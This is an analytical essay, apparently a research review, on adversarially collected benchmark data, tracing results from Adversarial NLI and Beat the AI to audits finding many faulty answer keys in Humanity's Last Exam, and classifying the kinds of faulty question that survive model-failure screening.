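Kiela and colleagues also write that each valid question took longer to produce with stronger models in the loop. The published times, which are for whole tasks of up to five questions, only partly support this. Tasks took an average of 552 seconds with BiDAF, the weakest model. They took longer with both stronger models, but the average was higher with BERT (722 seconds) than with RoBERTa, the strongest (686 seconds).

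Many of the questions were harder. Bartolo and colleagues classified 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions in SQuAD, the standard dataset their project built on, but for only 8% of the questions that fooled BiDAF. The new questions also needed more background knowledge and more steps of reasoning.

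But some of the difficulty was specific to one copy of the model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it answered 19.7% of the validation questions exactly right, even though the original copy had answered none of them correctly. The figure was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. So a sizeable minority of the questions were neither faulty nor especially hard. The original model missed them by chance, and requiring that a model fail selects these questions along with the difficult ones.

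### Is data like this worth having?

By 2021 researchers disagreed about whether to collect data this way. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected that year in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) summarises their objection as a worry that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural examples or concentrate on a narrow set of unusual ones. The data would then be less diverse than ordinary data, and a high score on it would mean less.

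Nie and colleagues had already found evidence to the contrary. When they replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, accuracy on the first round's development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and accuracy on the older datasets changed by at most half a percentage point. The models evidently learned something from these examples without forgetting the rest.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledged in the same year that unnatural data was a real risk. They recommended mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, putting several kinds of model in the loop, and continuing to test models on earlier rounds and on good ordinary test sets. *Beat the AI* supports the advice about mixing. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, and 72.1 after training on 10,000 questions that had fooled RoBERTa. When Bartolo and colleagues added the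 adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set instead, the SQuAD score didn't drop, and the score on questions that fool RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

The effect of the model in the loop was hard to isolate in these comparisons because the adversarial and ordinary datasets came from different projects, with different workers, instructions and pay.

### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, dealt with this by assigning workers at random. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and a third wrote questions without a model. Everyone worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each passage and got the same base pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

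The design usefully separates trying to fool a model from succeeding. For each passage, Kaushik and colleagues took the questions that had fooled BERT, the same number at random from everything the BERT group had written, and the same number from the group with no model. They trained several models on each of the three sets of about 11,300 questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for RoBERTa, which wasn't one of the models the writers had tried to fool.

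| RoBERTa's training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on questions written with no model | Tested on an existing question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, and did | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |

The existing set is a variant of Natural Questions, which none of these workers wrote. On that set, switching to writers who were trying to fool BERT lowered the score by only 0.4 points, and keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered the score by another 9.2. On the questions that had fooled BERT, the writers' efforts raised the score by 5.1 points, and the selection added only 1.2.

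The failure requirement caused most of the harm and little of the improvement. BERT and ELECTRA followed the same pattern when trained on these sets. On the questions that fooled BERT, both scored slightly worse when their training questions had been collected with the requirement than without it, though their results varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance.

One possible reason is that some of the writers' answers were wrong. In this study, a writer earned the 15-cent bonus for any question the model got wrong, even if nobody had confirmed the writer's answer. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues threw out a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked examples were wrong, so work with a 15% error rate could stay in.

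Suppose 5% of the roughly 50,000 questions written against BERT had wrong answers, and all of those questions fooled BERT. About 13,600 questions counted as successes, so about 18% of the successes would have wrong answers. The published results can't confirm this guess, because the successful questions may also have been stranger than the others. Kaushik and colleagues did find that questions written against a model needed more reasoning with numbers.

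On the *Beat the AI* test sets, which resemble the adversarial training data, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on the standard questions. But across twelve other question-answering datasets, training on adversarial data usually gave worse results. Adding the original 23,100 training questions removed nearly all of the loss on the existing question set, which again favours mixing, but it didn't make the adversarial data an advantage elsewhere.

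### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few. If the model improves after every round, writers have to keep finding new ways to fool it, so their examples should become more varied. To test this cheaply, they collected 20 rounds of NLI examples about only ten paragraphs from old books. One group of workers wrote without a model, another faced the same model throughout, and a third faced a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses.

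Unlike Adversarial NLI, this experiment had other workers check every hypothesis in all three groups, including those that hadn't fooled a model. It kept an example if all three checkers, or four out of five, agreed on its label. The final counts imply that checking removed 30.1% of the hypotheses written without a model, 35.4% of those written against the fixed model and 37.2% of those written against the improving one.

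A strict check apparently rejects a lot of ordinary writing too, which is another reason not to read Adversarial NLI's unconfirmed half as simply wrong. But the rejected share rose by 5 to 7 points when writers were trying to fool a model, even before the examples that succeeded were selected. The formula in the previous section treats the base error rate as fixed. In this experiment, trying to fool a model seems to have raised it by about a fifth, though harder examples could also have made the checkers disagree more.

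The researchers then tested the models on about 1,000 new examples about the same paragraphs, which NLI experts had written without a model in the loop. After the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best accuracy. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on data from the improving loop reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

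Trying to fool a model over many rounds also made the examples more diverse, which answers part of Bowman and Dahl's objection. Examples written against the improving model had the most varied vocabulary and were the least similar to each other. They were also longer and more complex, and their labels were harder to guess without reading the context.

This result is mostly compatible with the randomized study, because Wallace and colleagues trained on every example that passed the check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their result is good evidence for having people write examples meant to fool a strong model and then checking all of them, but it doesn't support discarding the valid examples that didn't fool the model.

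The gains were also narrow. On two NLI test sets about other texts, models trained on any of the three groups' data were about as accurate as the starting model, which had none of the new data. Each example from the improving loop cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that the extra cost was still worthwhile in their setting, where a few adversarial examples improved the model more than many ordinary ones.

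### Unfair tests

These examples can also make comparisons between models unfair, because a test made up of one model's failures puts that model at the bottom whatever its real ability. Adversarial NLI shows some of this effect. RoBERTa beat another model, XLNet, by 91.0% to 89.6% on MultiNLI. But on Adversarial NLI's third round, which writers had designed to fool RoBERTa, XLNet won by 48.3% to 44.4%, although both models had trained on the same data.

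Phang and colleagues, including Bowman, studied this more systematically with the 18 models mentioned earlier. Their automatic method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the test examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats. Filtering with stronger models produced harder test sets, and each set was especially hard for models built from the same base as the model used to filter it.

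The rankings became unreliable too. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. With scores this close together, a few examples can change a model's rank. Since the filter also favours examples that people disagree about, disputed labels can determine which model ranks first.

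Phang and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on wrong labels. If the remaining examples are too hard for every model, scores will be close to chance and therefore noisy. They found signs of the same unfairness in Adversarial NLI and in the *Beat the AI* data, but didn't draw strong conclusions from so few datasets. They advise against comparing models on adversarial tests without accounting for these effects, but not against the tests themselves.

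### What followed

When these studies were done, a crowd worker could fool a leading model in a few tries, and another could check the result by reading a paragraph. The models were small by today's standards, and researchers trained each one for a single task. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current models.

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience later kept the requirement that models fail, but asked specialists to write the questions. This makes apparent errors harder to check. Adversarial NLI could assign two or three verifiers to each one because almost any careful reader of English could do the job. Few people can confirm that a model is wrong about a research problem in physics, and they are expensive and may need hours for a single question.

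## What happened when Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that models failed?

Several groups have checked the published answers to Humanity's Last Exam and dispute between 15% and 30% of them, depending on the subject and on what they count as a fault. The requirement that models fail each question very probably contributed, but the exam's reviewers also had little time, and many questions are hard for anyone to check.

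### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for the exam, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each author supplied a question, a short answer that a program could check, and a written solution. Phan and colleagues then tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the author's key. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong.

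For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, while an appendix allows one model to be right. With five options and six models, the two rules give the same result, since one correct answer in six (17%) is below the 20% expected from guessing. They conflict for questions with images, which only four models attempted, because one in four (25%) is above 20%.

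The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of them (19%) produced questions that the models failed, and these went to human reviewers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the peer-reviewed account by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, shows that 6,000 candidates remained at an intermediate step before launch. At launch, Phan and colleagues published 2,700 questions and kept others private. They then paid readers to report errors, removed questions that had confirmed errors or were easy to find on the web, replaced some of them from a reserve, and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

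The 70,000 attempts may include many versions of the same question. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the guidelines encouraged authors to change the question, for example by adding answer options. Nobody outside the project can therefore tell how many separate questions the models eliminated.

### What the reviewers checked

All the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got between one and three reviews in the first round. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question. Reviewers had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but didn't have to verify it if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the question.

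In the first round, reviewers scored questions from 0 to 5, mainly on difficulty, academic level and how much revision they needed. A reviewer who wasn't convinced by an answer could choose "unsure" instead. In the second round, the organisers and the best reviewers used the first-round comments to pick questions for the exam.

Phan and colleagues used human reviewers because a question could be "adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge". Reviewers also had to check that the model's answer was actually wrong, since the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers. They were supposed to tidy up mathematical notation too. According to the instructions, models often got a question right afterwards, so bad typesetting had evidently caused some of the failures.

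The reviewers saw only the 13,000 questions left after the model check. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of these, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have had wrong keys.

To bring the share of wrong keys back down to 5%, reviewers would have had to catch 86% of them without rejecting any valid questions. That would be hard to do with five minutes per graduate-level question.

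### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam while testing its agents on it. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its literature agent, Crow, and independent experts. They found that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

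The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reproduces parts of FutureHouse's announcement, which gives the error rate more exactly as 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. These errors remained after the organisers' own audits and the paid search for mistakes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

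FutureHouse argued that requiring question writers to stump the models led to trick questions that confused the writers and reviewers as well. It also pointed out that reviewers didn't have to verify answers that would take more than five minutes to check.

### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They had already run two audits of 200 questions each, in which experts from American research universities checked the answers and the authors could defend them. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar problems. From the second, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam, with a margin of error of about five points for a sample of that size. At FutureHouse's suggestion, they then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the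 answers.

Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the two groups counted. When Phan and colleagues counted every question to which at least one expert objected, the rate rose from 18% to 25%, which is almost within FutureHouse's margin of error. They argue that one objection isn't enough, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer.

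Letting authors reply also lowers the rate. Authors will save some correct answers that outside reviewers had misjudged. But they may also save some wrong ones, because they usually know the material better than the reviewers and have a reason to defend their questions.

The two groups also asked different questions. FutureHouse looked for published research that contradicted an answer, while the organisers' experts judged whether the answer was right. Phan and colleagues point out that the exam deliberately includes knowledge from authors' own experiments, which may not appear in any paper. This is a fair objection to relying on the literature, but only a partial one, since FutureHouse says it counted direct conflicts and not merely missing support. (One of its published examples, about what adult snakeflies eat, does rest mostly on a failure to find evidence for the official answer.)

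Phan and colleagues add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer looking for a perfect answer will object unnecessarily. They also write that other expert-level benchmarks have similar disagreement, and cite a medical one whose builders found that doctors often disagree about complex health topics.

The comparison with medicine is a weak defence, because the exam's rules required every question to have one objectively correct answer. If qualified people still disagree after hearing from a question's author, the question doesn't meet that standard, even if the author is right. The organisers have since announced a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to correct regularly.

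### A repaired version of the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided whether each question was usable as published, and confirmed 668.

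If a question looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, models generated more, and the in-house experts chose from these or combined them. They repaired 1,143 questions this way and left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

The 27% figure probably understates how much of the exam is sound. Some of the repairs affected only the written solution, which isn't scored. Zhai and colleagues also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many humanities and engineering questions were labelled uncertain. Among the questions they didn't confirm, most of the question texts and about half of the answers were valid.

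Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs to measure the effect on scores. In this table, "repaired questions" are only those where the question or the key changed, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
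| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report that models gained 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty text or key. The faults had therefore made the models look considerably less capable than they were, but had not changed their ranking on the whole exam.

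These scores can also be used to estimate the share of questions that had a fault that mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the repaired questions and 9.95 on the whole exam. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up 9.95/38.0 of the exam, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

That 26% includes repairs to notation, so it isn't a count of wrong keys. In computer science, for example, 95% of the defects in the question texts were notation or formatting problems. In all five subjects, though, the most common defect in the answers was that they were wrong.

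The gains may be overstated because models helped with the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they favoured answers that models had suggested, similar models would score well on the repaired version whether or not those answers were right.

### Confidence and calibration

The organisers also asked each model how confident it was in its answers. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Phan and colleagues reported errors between 73 and 89 points for the eight models they tested at launch. They concluded that models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their ability.

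Wrong keys make these figures look worse. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 are right. If 20% of the keys are wrong and the model's mistakes are spread evenly, the grader accepts only 72 answers, so the model appears overconfident by 18 points. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error fell after the repairs, from 45 to 36 on the whole exam and from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

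The failure requirement distorts measured calibration even when every answer key is correct. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every question and gets about 80% of them right. If a benchmark keeps only the questions the model missed, the model will still be 80% confident about them but will get almost none right. Its calibration error on the benchmark will be about 80 percentage points, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set of questions.

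Selecting questions that models failed probably explains part of the exam's high errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which the organisers used to select questions, had errors between 83 and 89. Four models not used in the selection had errors between 73 and 87. The small difference could mean that the selection effect is modest, or that the other models tend to miss the same questions.

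Zhai and colleagues also looked at whether low confidence could help find faulty questions. When they repaired faulty question texts, the models' average confidence rose by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, depending on the model. Low confidence could therefore help reviewers decide which questions to check first, but it wouldn't help much in finding wrong keys. The key isn't part of the model's input, so a wrong key wouldn't itself lower the model's confidence.

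### Physics

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) came across similar problems while studying whether models can find mistakes in another model's reasoning. They needed physics questions with reliable answers, so they took the text-only, short-answer ones from Humanity's Last Exam, to which Yeadon had contributed. They removed those that didn't need several steps of reasoning, which left 99.

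The official answer was wrong or made no physical sense for 16 of the 99 questions. That count leaves out faults in the questions themselves. Yeadon and colleagues used 90 of the questions in their main study, but dropped 11 because they were ill-posed, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. Of the 79 they kept, 14 needed a corrected answer. So 25 of the 90 questions, or 28%, were faulty or had a wrong answer key.

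The checks fit together better than the headline numbers suggest:

| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | 200 from all subjects | Experts disagreed with the key after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert objected | 25% |
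| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the key | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | The question or key needed repair | about 26%, by the calculation above |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics | The key was wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 90 of the same questions | The text or the key was faulty | 28% |

Estimated error rates are 15% to 18% under strict definitions, which count only clearly wrong answers or disputes that remain after a reply, and 25% to 29% under looser ones. The samples are small and cover different subjects, so some of the agreement within each range may be due to chance.

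### Was the failure requirement to blame?

All these checks measure the finished exam, which combined the failure requirement with quick reviews and difficult subjects, so they can't show how many faults it would have had without that requirement. Comparing it with SimpleQA, where only about 3% of questions were faulty, doesn't isolate the requirement's effect either. SimpleQA had a milder requirement, but two people also had to agree on every answer, and its questions were about facts that people could look up.

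Reviewers can miss wrong keys but don't usually add them, so the harm from a quick review depends on what share of the questions they receive have wrong keys. The failure requirement raises that share, so thin review isn't really a competing explanation.

A more serious alternative explanation for the wrong keys is that the subjects are difficult. If specialists writing at the edge of their knowledge get 20% of their answers wrong, an exam like this would have many wrong keys even without checking questions against models. Phan and colleagues note that experts disagree more often in health and medicine. But such disagreement can't explain all the wrong keys, because mathematics has many too, and mathematicians can usually settle who is right. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't confirm, 37% of the mathematics answers were invalid, close to the 38% in biology and medicine.

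The number of attempts is another reason to doubt that authors' errors alone explain the result. If 20% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those stumped the models, 14,000 faulty questions would have passed, which is more than the 13,000 questions that passed in total. So either fewer than 20% of attempts had wrong keys, or models often gave the same wrong answer as the key. If every wrong key stumped the models and review left the share of faults unchanged, an error rate of only 2.9% among attempts would produce a faulty share of 15.4% in the exam, and a rate of 5.4% would produce a share of 29%. These figures are rough because the attempts include repeated attempts at the same question.

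Checking a sample of the roughly 57,000 rejected attempts would give a much better estimate of how much the model check raised the error rate. On most of those attempts, at least one model had agreed with the question writer. If only 1% of them had wrong answer keys, compared with 27% of the 13,000 that passed, the error rate among all attempts would be about 6%, and the model check would have more than quadrupled it. If the rejected attempts had wrong keys as often as those that passed, the check would not have changed the error rate. The audits that Phan and colleagues report cover only accepted questions.

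Checking the roughly 7,000 questions that the models failed but that didn't become candidates would also help, by showing how many wrong keys the reviewers caught.

Zhai and colleagues' scores weakly support FutureHouse's explanation. A valid question had to be hard enough to stump several models, but a question with a wrong key could be easy and still get in, so the faulty questions should be easier than the rest once corrected. This was true for most models. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the repaired questions right and, by the same arithmetic as before, about 40% of the others. For Grok 4.1 the figures were 43% and 24%, but for Gemini 3 Pro they were almost the same (49% and 48%).

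This isn't conclusive, because the models' help with the repairs could have produced the same pattern. So could wrong keys among the 689 uncertain questions, which would lower scores on the unrepaired part of the exam. If the organisers kept the answers that GPT-4o, o1 and the other models originally gave, they could test this more directly by comparing those answers with the corrected keys. If any of the models had given the corrected answer to a short-answer question, that question got into the exam only because its key was wrong.

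FutureHouse claims that the requirement also changed what authors wrote, by rewarding trick questions. None of these tests would settle that claim. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign specialists to write questions with or without the requirement, as Kaushik and colleagues did with crowd workers. Independent experts would then have to solve every question from both groups, including those the models got right.

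## What kinds of faulty question survive, and how do authors come to write them?

FutureHouse published some of the exam questions it disputed. One has a wrong answer, and another depends on a premise that chemists could dispute. Auditors of other benchmarks have found ambiguous wording, missing conventions, and keys that accept only one of several reasonable answers. These five kinds of fault overlap somewhat, but they differ in how easily they pass model screening and human review.

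### Wrong keys

One exam question asked how long someone may use a single-dose ampule (a sealed glass container of medicine) after puncturing it in a sterile environment. The answer key is one hour, and the author cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules. An independent expert agreed. A competent pharmacist would therefore answer that the ampule must be used immediately, and the grader would mark that wrong.

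A question like this nearly always meets the requirement that models fail it, unless the model has learned the same mistake. FutureHouse traced the confusion to a slide on a pharmacy board's website that had misled AI research tools and may also have misled the question's author.

Reviewers can easily miss a wrong key even when they read the question carefully, because nothing in the question looks odd. Among the exam questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't confirm, more than 92% of the question texts in mathematics and in biology and medicine were sound, but over a third of the answers were wrong.

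A reviewer can spot a few wrong keys by checking the answer itself. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam question about the angles between four stars. It asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the key is −√2. But 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative either, and a reviewer could have rejected the key without solving the problem. The right answer is 2 − √2. In another benchmark, PHYBench, the key to a question about two spacecraft is a long formula that equals zero, which a reviewer would notice only after doing the algebra.

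Authors also get simple questions wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treat percentage changes as fixed amounts. For example, a $1,000 machine that loses 10% of its value every year is worth $810 after two years, but an author who subtracts $100 each year gets $800.

### Ambiguous wording

UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, has a question about whether a particle on a spring could ever return to equilibrium faster with resistance below r₀ than with resistance r₀. The question never defines r₀, so a solver has to guess that it means the resistance for critical damping, at which the particle settles fastest without overshooting.

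The key is "no", but GPT-5.6 Sol answered "yes". The model is right if "return" means reaching the equilibrium point. A particle released from rest passes through that point if the resistance is below critical, whereas a critically damped particle approaches it but never reaches it. The key is right if "return" means settling there for good.

An ambiguous question meets the requirement only if the model picks the reading that the author didn't intend. It is therefore usually less likely to survive than a question with a wrong key, especially if the model must fail several times in a row.

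Reviewers are probably more likely to notice the problem if they attempt the question before they see the key, because the key shows which meaning the author intended. For two of their benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the official solution.

### Missing conventions

CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. Challenge 44 asks for the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice. The energy is a sum of terms, each the product of the operators for two neighbouring spins. Physicists write those operators either as Pauli matrices or as spin operators, which are half as large. Each term contains two operators, so the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

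The question sets the strength of each interaction to 1 but doesn't say which operators it uses. Two competent physicists could therefore calculate correctly and get energies that differ by a factor of four, and the key can match only one. The question also asks for the number of lowest-energy states, which rescaling the energy doesn't change, so a solver could get this part right and still fail. CritPt's official answers aren't public, so the auditors couldn't see which convention the author had used. They repaired the question by writing out the energy formula.

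When a question doesn't state which convention it uses, models trained on the same papers will often assume the same one. If the author used that convention too, the models answer correctly and the failure requirement removes the question. If the author used a less common one, every model may fail, so the requirement tends to keep questions where the omission leads models to a different answer from the author's.

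Specialists may not notice the gap either, since someone who has used one convention for years fills it in automatically. Missing data is easier to notice. A question in PRISM-Physics, another benchmark in the audit, asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options but gives no distance or speed, so anyone who tries to solve it will see the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information didn't determine an answer, and the grader rejected that because the key is 33 nanoseconds.

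In other questions, the author invents a world but leaves out some of its rules. Yeadon and colleagues dropped three exam questions about imaginary universes because the stated rules were too loose to give a unique answer. Inventing a universe is a sensible way to stop models from relying on memory, but the solver can't use standard physics to fill in a rule the author forgot.

### False or contestable premises

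Another question that FutureHouse disputed asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. A competent chemist would probably say radon, the scarcest one found in nature. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms.

FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid rather than a gas, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. It also found papers, including one from 2002, that listed the noble gases in terrestrial matter without oganesson. The answer key is right only if oganesson counts as a noble gas and a few short-lived atoms count as part of the Earth's matter.

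A trick like this is very likely to meet the requirement that frontier models fail, since a model that answers the ordinary question will fail every time. A specialist can see that the premise is doubtful, but a reviewer told to look for difficult questions may mistake the trick for difficulty.

Some questions contain false premises. Zhai and colleagues repaired a chemistry question that gave wrong molecular masses for a protein and a lipid, so no answer could satisfy all the figures. A reviewer can catch this error by doing the calculation. In the question texts the team examined, false facts were the most common fault in biology and medicine (33%), and ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete wording was the most common in physics (57%).

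### One defensible answer among several

An exam question that Yeadon and colleagues discarded uses Basquin's law, an engineering formula that relates the stress on a metal part to the number of load cycles it survives. The solver has to choose a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice.

In Basquin's law, the stress a part can survive falls as a power of the number of cycles. If the exponent is 0.1, that stress is 21% lower for 10⁷ cycles than for 10⁶. An engineer who chose 10⁶ when the answer key assumed 10⁷ would be marked wrong even if the rest of the calculation was correct.

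This fault is similar to a missing convention, because adding the limit to the question would repair it. But here the solver has to make a professional judgement, and competent people make it differently. The question will pass a failure requirement if the models usually choose 10⁶. This fault may be the hardest for a reviewer to see, because a reviewer who uses 10⁷, as the author did, will work through the whole problem, get the author's answer and approve it.

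Questions that ask for the "best" option have the same weakness. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) includes one whose key is the Product Backlog, a project team's list of planned work. The models chose another option, which the paper describes as defensible. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports 15 questions that all 60 models got wrong. Most of these questions ask for the best or most appropriate answer, though some were also hard for ordinary reasons, such as needing several steps of reasoning.

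### How often reviewers disagree

Ansari and colleagues had physics PhD students review 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The students decided whether the fault lay with the model, the grader, or the question and its key. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56. In 53 of those 56, one student thought the question or key was faulty and the other didn't.

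For 27% of the questions with two reviews, then, a project with a single reviewer could have reached either verdict, depending on who did the review. These students also had more help than most reviewers get, because they could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. A third review settled each disagreement, but few benchmarks can afford three physicists per question.

### Revising until the model fails

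Suppose an author writes challenge 44 with the energy formula included, and a live model solves it. To make the problem harder, the author could choose a more complicated lattice, but would then have to work out a new answer. Deleting the formula is much quicker. The model may then assume the other convention and fail, and the author can keep the original solution.

The real author may have forgotten the formula. But the example shows why poor revisions are tempting. An author can add a trick premise, omit a condition or use an obscure convention in a minute, with little or no new work on the answer, while a deeper problem needs a new solution that the author could also get wrong.

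*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) gives a rare first-hand account of writing questions to fool a strong model. The three researchers, all with postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, spent almost 30 hours writing 100 questions about short passages on Dynabench. An annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model.

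The question writers improved as they learned how the model tended to answer. The success rate for people working alone rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the last. Some of their strategies made the questions harder in a useful way, such as asking about causes or requiring an understanding of the whole paragraph. Others exploited quirks, such as the model's tendency to give short answers. For example, one question asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the key was "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean".

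The annotators also relied on convoluted grammar. One question, which begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", asks what Buffy knew about the person she was protecting when she let herself be killed by an enemy. Romero Diaz and colleagues admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real uses. They suggest that platforms score questions for naturalness.

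Tiredness mattered too. When all three worked together, each success took well over an hour of their combined time. They disagreed about which questions would fool the model, and sometimes submitted one without finishing the discussion because the session felt unproductive.

Some projects explicitly ask for tricky questions. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a benchmark about understanding AI research papers, told its paid question writers to put misleading phrasing and partial truths into the wrong options. Only questions that three models all got wrong went on to human checks. A partly true option can be a fair test of careful reading, but a competent reader might also defend it as correct.

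Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a recruiting page for Humanity's Last Exam, asked for a prompt that would "stump the AI model or cause it to 'break'". It also asked for a valid question and a definitive solution. An author can see immediately whether the model has failed, but may never find out that the question was invalid.

A project can require difficult questions and still discourage tricks. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 questions from 49 mathematicians and accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it. Their guidelines said that models shouldn't fail merely because of a trivial misunderstanding, such as reading a variable called π as the number π.

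### When the model is right

Testing questions against a live model while writing them can also lead authors to check the wrong ones. Authors have to go back to a question when the model's answer matches the key, though such a question is probably sound. But when the answer differs from the key, the platform marks the question as a success and the author moves on, even though this is when the key most needs to be rechecked.

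Romero Diaz and colleagues made this mistake in two of their 100 questions, selecting the wrong text as the answer. They noticed both errors themselves, but the platform counted the two questions as successes, along with 45 that really had fooled the model. Known wrong keys therefore made up 2% of the questions they wrote but about 4% of the successes.

Researchers have found wrong answer keys by checking questions where models disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on four sets of statistics questions, then checked the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One had put three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

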